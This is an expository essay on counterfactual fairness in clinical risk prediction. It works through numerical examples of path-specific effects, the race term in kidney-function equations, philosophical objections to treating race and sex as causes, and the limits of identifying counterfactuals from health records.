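Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.2% of male applicants to its graduate school and 34.6% of female applicants. The rates did not differ significantly within departments, and the overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into (an instance of Simpson's paradox). Bhadane and colleagues proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here, even if some unmeasured factor influences both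 the choice of department and admission. Admissions could therefore treat men and women equally within every department and still violate counterfactual fairness. Similarly, a clinical model could give identical risks to men and women with the same disease and still violate it if one sex has the disease more often.

Silva replied that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only when the predictor uses only U and U is independent of A. Counterfactual fairness also allows a predictor to use observed variables that A does not affect, and these can differ between groups. Suppose the women in a hospital's records are older than the men because women live longer. Sex does not affect date of birth, so a model that predicts risk from age alone is counterfactually fair with respect to sex. It still gives women higher predicted risks on average.

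Silva is right about this, but the exception is narrow in medicine because, apart from age, a health record contains few entries that sex or race could not have affected. If U is independent of sex among patients of the same age, a model that uses only age and U can give men and women different average risks only because their ages differ. It cannot reflect a disease that is more common in one sex at every age. For such differences, the objection to demographic parity also applies to counterfactual fairness.

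### Why demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter also claimed a converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They called the original predictor's output U and defined a new predictor that returns U. U has the same distribution in every group, as a background variable should, and the new predictor does not change when A changes and U is held fixed. In their version, the person who builds the predictor also chooses the causal model, and they acknowledged that the modification need not work if somebody has already specified that model.

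Silva objects that calling a number U does not make it a background cause. The predictor computes its output from X and A, so if the patient had belonged to the other group, X might have been different, and the output might have changed as a result.

His counterexample has a single measurement, X. Each patient has two potential values of it, X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1, and the record contains only the one for the patient's actual group. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ across patients, and group membership is independent of both. To use made-up numbers, let the average be 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The predictor is the patient's distance from the average of her own group, in standard deviations:

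Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Ŷ has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Calculating Ŷ requires only the mean and standard deviation of each group, which are available from the records.

A patient in group 0 with a value of 70 has a prediction of (70 − 50)/10 = 2. To find what her prediction would have been in group 1, we need the distribution of X₁ among patients with X₀ = 70. By the usual formula for two correlated normal variables, this distribution is normal with mean 60 + 20ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²). Her counterfactual prediction therefore has mean 2ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²).

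| Correlation ρ | Her expected value in group 1 | Her counterfactual prediction, mean (standard deviation) | Mean absolute gap over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 (0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1 (0.87) | 0.80 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 (1) | 1.13 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. But the three cases in the table would produce the same hospital records, since nobody observes both values for one patient. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not reveal ρ, because it would show only one value per person.

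Silva grants that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity can coincide under strong causal assumptions. In the equation X = A + U, both potential values of X share the same U, so ρ is 1. If the variables are normal, any linear combination of A and X that satisfies demographic parity must be a function of X − A, which is U, so it is counterfactually fair. The laboratory example works the same way. If the equation instead has a separate error term for each group, the equivalence no longer holds, and no data could show which equation is right.

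Silva is therefore right that the converse fails, and equal distributions of predicted risk in two groups do not show that a predictor is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter's first theorem is still useful as a test. If the causal model makes all of a predictor's inputs independent of A once A's effects have been removed, a hospital that finds different distributions in the two groups knows that the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

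### Experiments with simple group corrections

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared predictors on the law-school data, including two simple corrections for demographic parity. The first takes a student's distance from the group average in standard deviations, as in Silva's example, and converts it to the scale of the whole population. The second takes the student's rank within the group and assigns the grade found at the same rank in the whole population. They tested for group differences with the Kruskal-Wallis test, in which a low p-value is evidence that the groups' predictions differ.

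| Predictor | RMSE | p-value for differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Unaware | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Fair K | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Fair Add | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Distance from group average | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rank within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Both corrections were more accurate than Fair K, which supports the view that estimating a single hidden variable discards useful information. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they outperform all three existing methods in accuracy is overstated, because Fair Add had a lower error than either. However, Fair Add failed the test for demographic parity, and its residuals differed between groups. Silva attributes this to an incorrect causal model. He also objects that the method labelled "Level 1" in the paper is fairness through unawareness, the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

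The paper also includes a health example, but its data are synthetic, so it is not evidence about real patients. Rosenblatt and Witter generated the data from their own causal model, loosely based on a well-known study of racial bias in an algorithm for allocating health care. They state that the example corroborates their findings, but they report no results for it in the paper and refer readers to the code.

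Rosenblatt and Witter also think people will trust a fair predictor more if it keeps the uncorrected predictor's ranking within each group. Both corrections do this, whereas Fair K and Fair Add considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Silva doubts that the ranking is worth preserving, since first-year grades are so noisy that a regression ranks students poorly to begin with. In a hospital, preserving it has the clear benefit of leaving the AUROC within each group unchanged, but the corrected risks no longer reflect real differences between groups in how common the disease is.

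### How the records arose

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, asked which group criterion matches counterfactual fairness when one knows why A and Y are associated in the data. Let W be the part of the record that A does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor in their framework uses only W, so each group criterion becomes a question of independence:

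- Demographic parity holds if W is independent of A.
- Equalized odds holds if W is independent of A among people with the same Y.
- Calibration holds if Y is independent of A among people with the same W.

They use "calibration" to mean that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group. This is weaker than group calibration as defined earlier, because the outcome rate need not equal the predicted risk.

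Under measurement error, counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch give the example of police reporting crimes more often for one race. In a clinical version, suppose men and women have equally many heart attacks but doctors miss more of them in women. Sex then affects the recorded diagnosis but not the disease. If a genetic risk factor for the disease is equally common in both sexes, a predictor based on it has the same distribution in men and women. Demographic parity is harmless here because the difference in recorded rates is an error. But if sex directly changed the true rate of heart attacks, the causal graph would have the same arrows into the recorded diagnosis, and the same mathematical result would hold. Demographic parity would then hide a real difference in risk. Deciding which explanation is right requires medical knowledge.

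When selection into the data depends on the label, counterfactual fairness leads to equalized odds. In the clinical example from Anthis and Veitch, the data include only people who had laboratory tests, and both disease and socioeconomic status affect who gets tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of both rich and poor people have the disease. Among the rich, 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy get tested. Among the poor, 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy do. As a result, 18% of the tested rich patients and 40% of the tested poor patients have the disease. Suppose also that a marker unaffected by wealth is positive in 70% of sick and 10% of healthy people. A model that flags everyone with the marker has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity because it flags 21% of the tested rich patients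 and 34% of the tested poor ones. Calibration fails too, since 61% of the flagged rich patients are sick, compared with 82% of the flagged poor patients.

If people enter the data because of the predictors rather than the outcome, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration. Anthis and Veitch describe a bank whose customers depend on both financial records and group membership. A medical counterpart is a clinic that accepts men with moderately high blood pressure but women only if theirs is very high. Suppose sex affects neither blood pressure nor the risk of stroke at a given blood pressure. The women at the clinic then have higher blood pressure and more strokes, on average, than the men, and a model based on blood pressure predicts higher risk for them. But a man and a woman with the same predicted risk are equally likely to have a stroke, as calibration requires.

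Anthis and Veitch confirmed these correspondences on an income dataset to which they added a simulated group and each type of bias. The table shows how much each measure differs between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Added bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
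| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each row, the difference is close to zero only for the matching criterion. The experiment tests the mathematics but does not show whether real records have any of these structures. Anthis and Veitch also proved that, under certain conditions, the most accurate fair predictor in selected data is the most accurate predictor of any kind in an unselected population.

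Anthis and Veitch's results rest on three assumptions: nothing in the model influences A, nothing confounds A with the other variables, and the association between A and Y is "purely spurious". The last assumption means that the rest of the record adds no information about Y once we know A and W. This excludes ordinary mediators. If sex affects blood pressure and blood pressure affects stroke, blood pressure predicts stroke even after we account for sex and W. Much of clinical prediction relies on such variables, and Anthis and Veitch leave these cases to future work.

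The remaining assumption, called faithfulness, is that no causal effects cancel out exactly. Silva's predictor violates this assumption because it subtracts the group average to cancel the effect of A on X, so his counterexample does not contradict the theorem. But training a predictor to satisfy a group criterion may create the same kind of cancellation, in which case satisfying the criterion does not establish counterfactual fairness.

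### Demographic parity among patients with the same background

The newer paper *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* replaces ordinary demographic parity with a stricter version. It assumes a background variable V, such as a student's ability or a patient's frailty, that is independent of A and can be recovered exactly from the record and A. The rest of the record also depends on chance. Constructing a counterfactual means keeping V, changing A, and drawing the chance events again. A man's counterfactual record is a random draw from the records of women with the same frailty.

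Under this definition, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity conditional on V, meaning that among people with the same V, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. V itself has the same distribution in every group, so averaging over V gives ordinary demographic parity, and the medical objection still applies.

In Silva's example, the unknown quantity was the correlation between a patient's two potential values. Redrawing the chance events settles this correlation by definition, because the two values then share only V. The standard definition instead keeps the same chance events in the counterfactual world. With redrawing, a patient who happened to catch an infection might not have it in the counterfactual world. The predictor may still use the infection, provided that predictions for equally frail men and women have the same distribution.

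In experiments on simulated data, a method that enforced only ordinary demographic parity removed the difference between groups but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. On records of Black and white law students, it left 8.8%, while the conditional method left 0.9%. Both methods had about 5% more error than the unconstrained predictor on these records.

These figures depend on how the researchers estimated V. When they used a neural network instead of the causal model from 2017, the conditional method reduced counterfactual unfairness to 20% of its original level but left 77% of the ordinary group difference. This suggests that the estimated V still differed by race. The method for ordinary demographic parity nearly eliminated the group difference but made the measured counterfactual unfairness almost 17 times larger.

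### Image classifiers

Photographs allow a more direct test, because software can edit a face to change its apparent sex. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited pictures from the CelebA and LFW collections and had people discard poor edits, which left 230 images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. They then trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. They measured how often a prediction changed between the original and the edited picture. They also measured how far each classifier was from equalized odds, using the largest difference between the sexes in prediction rates among pictures with the same true label.

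| Training method | CelebA: changed predictions | CelebA: equalized-odds difference | LFW: changed predictions | LFW: equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Paired pictures | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Paired pictures with distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

Training classifiers on pairs of original and edited pictures, to encourage them to treat both alike, made them fairer by the counterfactual measure but slightly less fair by equalized odds. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is associated with sex but not caused by its physical characteristics. The edits did not change hair length, so the training did not penalize classifiers for relying on it. When the researchers edited hair length instead, 20.4% of predictions on CelebA changed for the classifier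 trained on pairs, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. They also proved that, for a counterfactually fair classifier in this situation, the equalized-odds difference cannot exceed a limit set by how strongly its predictions depend on such a feature.

Silva described the same gap for variables that A does not affect. In a chest X-ray, the hospital's scanner might be like hair length if some groups of patients go more often to hospitals with older machines. A model could then be counterfactually fair with respect to race, as defined by edited images, and still make more errors for one race.

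To reduce the dependence on hair length, Jung and colleagues trained the paired classifier to match the ordinary classifier's averaged response to the two pictures, a technique called distillation. This greatly reduced the equalized-odds difference on both datasets, while accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1% on CelebA and from 90.9% to 89.3% on LFW.

Jung and colleagues take the weak effect of group-fairness methods on counterfactual fairness as a sign that the faithfulness assumption may not hold for trained classifiers. On LFW, one such method cut the equalized-odds difference from 7.7 to 2.2 points but reduced the share of changed predictions only from 18.1% to 16.1%. On CelebA, however, the same method more than halved the share of changed predictions.

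## Which effects of race, sex and age a clinical prediction may keep

In its original form, counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the sensitive attribute on a prediction, whether the effect runs through blood pressure, income, an earlier diagnosis or a doctor's prejudice. Doctors will often want to keep some of these effects because they help predict who will fall ill.

Take heart attacks, with made-up numbers. Suppose that being male raises blood pressure. Suppose also that doctors look harder for heart disease in men, so an equally ill man ends up with one more heart diagnosis on his record. Each diagnosis brings a prescription. With A = 1 for men,

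blood pressure = 130 + 6A + U₁

diagnoses = 1 + A + U₂

prescriptions = diagnoses + U₃

A risk model that omits sex computes

risk in % = 5 + 0.2 × (blood pressure − 130) + 1.5 × diagnoses + 0.5 × prescriptions

A man with a blood pressure of 142, three diagnoses and four prescriptions has a predicted risk of 13.9%. His counterfactual version has a blood pressure of 136, two diagnoses and three prescriptions, and a predicted risk of 10.7%. Of the 3.2-point gap, 1.2 points come from blood pressure and 2.0 from the extra diagnosis and its prescription. Counterfactual fairness removes the whole gap, but a cardiologist would want to keep the 1.2 points, since high blood pressure damages arteries whatever caused it. There is a good case for removing the other 2.0 points, because they reflect how hard doctors looked for illness.

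### Removing only some paths

Path-specific fairness removes a sensitive attribute's influence along chosen causal paths and leaves its influence along the others. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines unfair treatment as an effect of the attribute along "disallowed" paths. In its example, an agency hires construction workers, and gender affects both how many children an applicant has and how she does on a strength test. The agency may use the test because the job is physical, but it may not penalize her for having children. If the agency were hiring accountants, it could not justify using the strength test either.

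*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If every path is unfair, this is the same as the original counterfactual fairness criterion.

The two papers enforce fairness differently. Nabi and Shpitser require the average effect along the unfair paths to stay within chosen limits. They look for the probability distribution closest to the data that meets this requirement, and make predictions from it. This generally means averaging over the values that the affected variables might take instead of using the patient's own. In the heart example, the model would ignore how many diagnoses this man has. Nabi and Shpitser think some loss of information is unavoidable, because using all of it as effectively as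 possible produces the unfairness.

Chiappa and Gillam avoid much of that loss by correcting the affected variables. Their procedure follows Pearl's three steps, but the action step changes A only on the unfair links. For the man above, abduction gives U₂ = 1 and U₃ = 1. Without the effect of sex on diagnoses, he would have two diagnoses and therefore three prescriptions. His blood pressure stays at 142, and his corrected risk is 11.9%. The amount removed is the effect of sex on diagnoses, multiplied by everything a diagnosis adds to the prediction:

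1 × (1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.0

The prescriptions need correcting even though sex has no direct effect on them, because they inherit the difference in diagnoses.

This calculation used women as the baseline and deleted one of the man's diagnoses. But if doctors are missing heart disease in women, it makes more sense to use men as the baseline and add the missing diagnosis to the woman's record. The man then keeps his 13.9% risk, and the counterfactual woman's risk rises from 10.7% to 12.7%. The gap is 1.2 points with either baseline, so both versions satisfy the criterion. But everyone's risk is 2 points higher with men as the baseline, which could decide who gets treated.

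The original paper already allowed for such choices. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues define a path-dependent version of their criterion and illustrate it with Berkeley's graduate admissions, where a university might accept the effect of sex that operates through an applicant's choice of department and treat any remaining effect as unfair.

The total effect alone can also hide a problem. Silva discusses an example from a survey by Plečko and Bareinboim in which one gender is less productive by one unit and the employer's pay rule adds one unit for that gender. The two effects cancel, so each person's expected salary would be the same if they were the other gender, although the pay rule plainly favours one gender. Silva replies that he and his colleagues meant their criterion for building predictors, not for judging existing salaries, and that anyone who wants to keep the effect through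 productivity can use a path-specific version. That reply is reasonable for a hospital that builds its own model, but a hospital checking a model it has bought is auditing, and a small total gap should not reassure it much.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing every causal arrow among thousands of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values is impractical. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a template, the standard fairness model, with only four groups of variables: the sensitive attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators M and the confounders Z, which here means variables associated with A but not caused by it. Arrows run from A to M and Y, from Z to M and Y, and from M to Y, while A and Z may share unobserved causes. The analyst doesn't have to say how the variables inside Z or M affect each other.

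The template splits the average difference between two groups into three parts. Let Y(a) be the outcome if everyone had been in group a. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the outcome if everyone had been in group a but had the mediators they would have had in group a′. The same formulas apply when a prediction replaces Y.

For an example with all three effects, suppose the hospital adds sex and age to its heart model, with 1.5 points for being male and 2 points for each decade over 60. The women in the records are on average five years older than the men. In the table, a stands for men and a′ for women.

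| Effect | Formula | Plain reading | Heart example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct | E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)] | Change sex, but leave blood pressure, diagnoses and prescriptions as they would be for women | +1.5 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a)] | Keep everyone male, but switch the mediators from men's values to women's | −3.2 |
| Spurious, for group a | E[Y(a)] − E[Y given A = a] | Compare making everyone male with looking at the actual men | depends on the mix of ages |

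The full difference between men and women is the direct effect, minus the indirect effect, plus the women's spurious effect minus the men's. Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the indirect effect because they measure it in the reverse direction, whereas Nabi and Shpitser measure it forwards and add it. Here the spurious part is −1.0 because the women are five years older, so the total is 1.5 − (−3.2) − 1.0 = 3.7 points. Someone who looked only at average predictions would see the 3.7 but not how it arose.

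The indirect effect of 3.2 points still mixes the blood pressure that a cardiologist wants to keep with the diagnoses that she wants to correct, since both are mediators. Carey and Wu list this as a main problem with the natural indirect effect. The template is easy to fill in, but it can't by itself separate the two, which is the most important distinction in the heart example. To separate them, the analyst has to split the mediators and justify more arrows in the causal graph.

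Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out in an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of young and old applicants, the natural direct effect is zero, although gender affects every decision. Among female applicants, who are younger on average, the effect is a disadvantage of 3.6 points.

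Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) applied the template to health records in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*. Their mediators are the contents of the clinical record, such as diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. Their confounders are the other demographic variables, illnesses known before the visit, and how often the patient uses health care. They prefer path-specific fairness to the original criterion because it lets them link each effect to a known problem in medicine, such as a clinician's bias or unequal access to care.

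Kashyap and colleagues make a strong assumption when they treat the number of visits as a confounder that stands in for unmeasured social conditions. If patients of one race stay away because doctors have treated them badly, race affects visits, and visits are a mediator. The same difference would then count as part of the indirect effect instead of the spurious one. Postcodes raise the same difficulty. Plečko and Bareinboim give them as an example of a confounder, while Kusner and colleagues, in their policing example, treat a person's neighbourhood as an effect of race. It is also unclear whether records can support estimates of these effects at all.

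### Who decides which paths to keep

No calculation can sort paths into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue" and treat human intuition as the gold standard. Plečko and Bareinboim want engineers to measure the effects, and domain experts, social scientists, policymakers and lawyers to interpret them and say which ones society should tolerate.

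The grounds for deciding which effects a prediction may keep come from American law. The doctrine of disparate treatment forbids treating someone differently because of race or sex, which corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral but hurt one group more, and it can cover indirect and spurious effects as well. An employer can defend such a rule by showing a "business necessity". *Mind the Gap* (2024) extends business necessity to whatever is useful to the decision-maker. That extension fits medicine badly, because a variable can help a hospital plan its beds or billing without helping the patient.

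In the Berkeley example, Kusner and colleagues rely instead on the premise that applicants choose their departments freely. That premise doesn't carry over to medicine either, since few patients choose their blood pressure.

A better test for a hospital is whether the path changes the patient's illness or only the record of it. Suppose that racism in hiring lowers a man's income and that poverty raises his risk of diabetes. The whole path is unjust, but his risk is real, and he could be denied screening if the model removed the path. By contrast, the extra diagnosis in the heart example came from additional testing, which changed only the record.

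Access to care is harder to classify. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on record, which lowers the predicted risk, and more untreated disease, which raises the true risk. The number of visits reflects both effects. Whether to keep a path also depends on how the prediction is used, much as the strength test was acceptable for builders but not for accountants. An insurer setting premiums might need to remove a path that a hospital should keep when offering preventive drugs.

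In philosophy, *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) similarly argues that a counterfactual difference is necessary but not sufficient for wrongful unfair treatment. It gives the example of a company that needs a Spanish speaker and tests applicants' Spanish. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied the language, fails. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, but the company has not wronged him. On this view, a counterfactual difference in a clinical model's predictions is a reason to examine the causal paths that produce it.

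Their position also implies that spurious effects are never unfair treatment in this sense. Their example is a parole algorithm that, like the age-only risk model above, gives men and women different average results only because their ages differ. Loi and colleagues accept that the algorithm might be unfair for other reasons, such as unequal error rates. Disparate impact law, as Plečko and Bareinboim read it, could prohibit the algorithm. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it is addressing a complaint from an individual patient or from a group before it decides how to handle confounders.

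The choice of permitted paths also determines which group criterion a model comes close to. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) tested this by removing different sets of effects from its data. The predictor with no permitted paths came closest to demographic parity and furthest from predictive parity, which Anthis and Veitch call calibration. Permitting the indirect and spurious effects should move a predictor toward predictive parity and away from demographic parity, so hospitals that want calibrated risks have a practical reason to permit more paths.

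### Race in the kidney-function equation

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Failing kidneys leave more of it in the blood. *A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2009) gives a formula that uses creatinine, age, sex and race. It multiplies the estimate by 1.159 if the patient is Black, because Black participants in the studies behind it had, on average, higher measured filtration rates than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) removed race, and a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended the change that same year.

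For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives 63 if he is Black and 54 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the 2009 equation's race multiplier alone could determine whether he is diagnosed.

Is the multiplier fair? The answer depends on what race is assumed to affect. Let G be the logarithm of true kidney function and C the logarithm of creatinine, with A = 1 for patients recorded as Black:

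G = U₁ + ηA

C = −G + δA + U₂

Here η is the effect of race on kidney function, and δ is its effect on creatinine among people whose kidneys work equally well, for example through diet or muscle. A simplified version of the equation estimates G as −C + cA. The constant c is the logarithm of the multiplier, about 0.15 in the 2009 equation and zero in the 2021 one. Substituting for C gives

estimate = U₁ − U₂ + (η − δ + c)A

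The counterfactual gap is therefore η − δ + c. A path-specific criterion that keeps the effect on the kidneys and removes only the effect on creatinine requires the gap to equal η, so c must equal δ.

| Assumed effect of race | Gap without multiplier | Gap with multiplier | Counterfactually fair | Path-specifically fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | c | without | without |
| Creatinine only | −δ | c − δ | with, if c = δ | with, if c = δ |
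| Kidney function only | η | η + c | neither, unless c = −η | without |
| Both | η − δ | η − δ + c | only if the effects cancel | with, if c = δ |

These rows are assumptions, not findings about biology. The association that led to the multiplier doesn't establish any of them, because it could also have come from how the studies recruited participants.

The "creatinine only" row repeats the red-car example, in which a predictor has to use race to undo race's effect on an input. The row below it can mislead if worse living conditions and worse care reduce kidney function in Black patients by about 14% (η = −0.15) and race has no other effect on creatinine. The 2009 multiplier would then satisfy counterfactual fairness almost perfectly by making damaged kidneys appear healthy. The multiplier fails the path-specific criterion in that case.

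Dropping race from the creatinine equation for kidney function reduced accuracy, whether or not dropping it was fair. Inker and colleagues found that the 2009 equation, which included race, overestimated measured kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Their new equation, which omits race, underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others.

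The 2021 equation still includes sex and age. At the same creatinine level, its estimate of kidney function is about 17% lower at age 70 than at age 40. If a hospital treated age as a sensitive attribute and removed all its effects, a 70-year-old might get a drug dose meant for younger kidneys. It would be more sensible to remove only particular paths from age to the prediction, such as doctors ordering fewer tests because they assume that an old patient's symptoms are normal.

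### The objection that race and sex are not causes

Everything so far has assumed that a model can change a patient's race or sex and leave the patient otherwise the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal graph represents sex as one variable and its supposed effects, such as social roles and other people's expectations, as separate variables downstream. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these roles and expectations are part of what makes sex the social category it is. If so, one cannot change a patient's sex and then work out the effect on them, because they are part of what was changed.

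Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a related problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Saying what would have happened if a Black patient had been white requires a theory of what race is and a judgement about which imagined world is most like ours, such as whether he would have the same parents or live in the same street. Different answers give different counterfactual patients, and which is right cannot be determined from patient data.

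Kusner and colleagues answered an earlier form of the objection in 2017. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat changing someone's race in a model as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers have changed the race that employers perceive by sending them identical job applications under different names.

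Silva (2024) is more dismissive of the argument that, because race is complex and there is no single way to change it, no aspect of race can be a cause. He calls this a "zombie" argument. He also quotes a jibe that many statisticians who make such claims have worked for the company behind the SAT, which has an interest in denying that race can affect test scores. He does not mention either of the two papers.

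The reply succeeds against the claim that race can't be a cause because nobody can manipulate it. Some aspects of race are easy to manipulate. For example, changing the race field in the 2009 kidney equation moves the 60-year-old's result from 54 to 63, and no theory of race is needed to understand that. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are arguing about what the categories consist of, and a list of narrower changes doesn't answer their argument. If poverty and bad treatment are part of what race is, they are not its effects, even if each can be changed separately. The remark about statisticians' employers is irrelevant to this argument.

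Legal practice only partly supports the defenders. Nabi and Shpitser cite an American court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. Judges evidently find such counterfactuals meaningful. But the court's question holds the rest of the person fixed, so it concerns the direct effect. The original form of counterfactual fairness requires recomputing everything that race affects, which is where the critics see the difficulty. Plečko and Bareinboim correctly point out that the counterfactuals are well defined given a structural causal model, but this leaves open whether the model describes anything real.

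The objection is therefore strongest against removing the total effect of race and weakest against removing the effect along a specific path. Someone could lead the doctor to believe that a patient is white, or have the laboratory leave out the multiplier. An analyst can define path-specific fairness in terms of such changes, as long as they say which aspect of race or sex each path represents.

The three attributes also differ in what it would mean to change them. Every patient has been another age, although changing a 70-year-old's age to 40 would remove thirty years of medical history. Nabi and Shpitser note that chance decides sex at conception, so one can at least imagine the change happening then. Race has no comparable moment, because a child gets it from the same parents who pass on their neighbourhood, wealth and genes. Anyone who changes a patient's race in a model therefore has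 to state which of these also change.

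## What health records can and cannot say about a counterfactual patient

Once a hospital has decided which aspects of race or sex to change and which effects to remove, it must compute the counterfactual patient. This requires the causal graph, the equation for every variable that the attribute affects, and the distribution of the background variables, including any differences between groups. Health records alone cannot provide this information, so it was assumed in the examples so far.

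A causal quantity is identified if only one value for it is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The average effect of an attribute on a group is sometimes identified, but an individual patient's counterfactual gap usually is not, unless the analyst assumes a particular form for the equations, such as X = U + 0.8A.

### Different models, same records

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reduce the problem to counting in *PC-Fairness*. However complicated the background variables are, if a yes-or-no variable has a single yes-or-no cause, people can respond to that cause in only four ways. If the variable is a heart diagnosis and the cause is sex, for example, a patient might get the diagnosis as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or never. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women in the records have the diagnosis, that men and women have the same mix of the four types,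 and that a risk model adds 10 points for the diagnosis.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed as either sex | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Diagnosed only as a man | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Diagnosed only as a woman | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Never diagnosed | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Diagnosed women who would also be diagnosed as men | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Mean absolute gap in predicted risk | 2 points | 5.2 points | 10 points |

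All three models fit the records perfectly. They would also fit the results of an experiment that assigned sex at random, since 60% of men and 40% of women would again have the diagnosis. In each model, being male raises the average prediction by 2 points. But the models have different implications for a woman who has the diagnosis. In model 1 she would also have it as a man, so her prediction would stay the same. In model 3 she would not have it as a man, so her prediction would drop by 10 points. Silva's example with two normally distributed measurements had the same problem.

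More data would reduce only some of the error. The figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 men in the records and about 0.1 points with a million. But even with a million men, the chance that the diagnosed woman would also have the diagnosis as a man could be anything from 0 to 100%. An additional assumption would help more. For example, if being male never prevents a diagnosis, then nobody is diagnosed only as a woman, and only model 1 remains possible. But we cannot confirm that assumption from the records.

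The number of possible types also grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no entry with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes and therefore 2 to the power of 1,024 types, a number with 309 digits. Analysts of large records have to restrict the equations, and the counterfactual patients depend on the restriction.

### Problems particular to health records

**Unmeasured common causes.** The example assumed that men and women have the same mix of types. A similar assumption about racial groups is much less plausible. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) points out that a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, economic status and neighbourhood, which probably affect almost everything measured later. If a hospital does not record these factors, a regression on race counts their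 effects as effects of race.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) considers hidden causes that the sensitive attribute might share with the mediators, with the observed confounders, or with the outcome. If there are none, the formula for the counterfactual outcome breaks into simpler factors. The formula cannot be simplified this way if all three kinds are possible, and the paper calculates bounds instead.

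Hidden causes can also connect two entries in the record. In the earlier heart example, being male added 6 points of blood pressure and, separately, one diagnosis, because doctors looked harder for heart disease in men. Suppose an unrecorded inherited condition, equally common in both sexes, raises both blood pressure and the number of diagnoses, so that each extra point of blood pressure goes with 0.05 more diagnoses. An analyst who mistakes this association for an effect of blood pressure will attribute 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 of men's extra diagnosis to blood pressure and only 0.7 to doctors' behaviour. The total effect of sex on diagnoses is still 1, so the original form of counterfactual fairness is unaffected in this linear model. But a path-specific correction for doctors' behaviour would remove only 1.4 points of a man's risk instead of 2.0.

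Hospital records cover only people who sought care. Suppose that chest pain has a serious cause in half of all cases, for men and women alike, and that everyone with a serious cause goes to the emergency department. Of those whose pain is harmless, 60% of the women go but only 20% of the men. In the records, 83% of the men and 63% of the women then have a serious cause. A causal model that assumes the same background variables for both sexes would estimate that being male raises the risk of a serious cause, and would adjust the men's predicted risks for an effect that does not exist.

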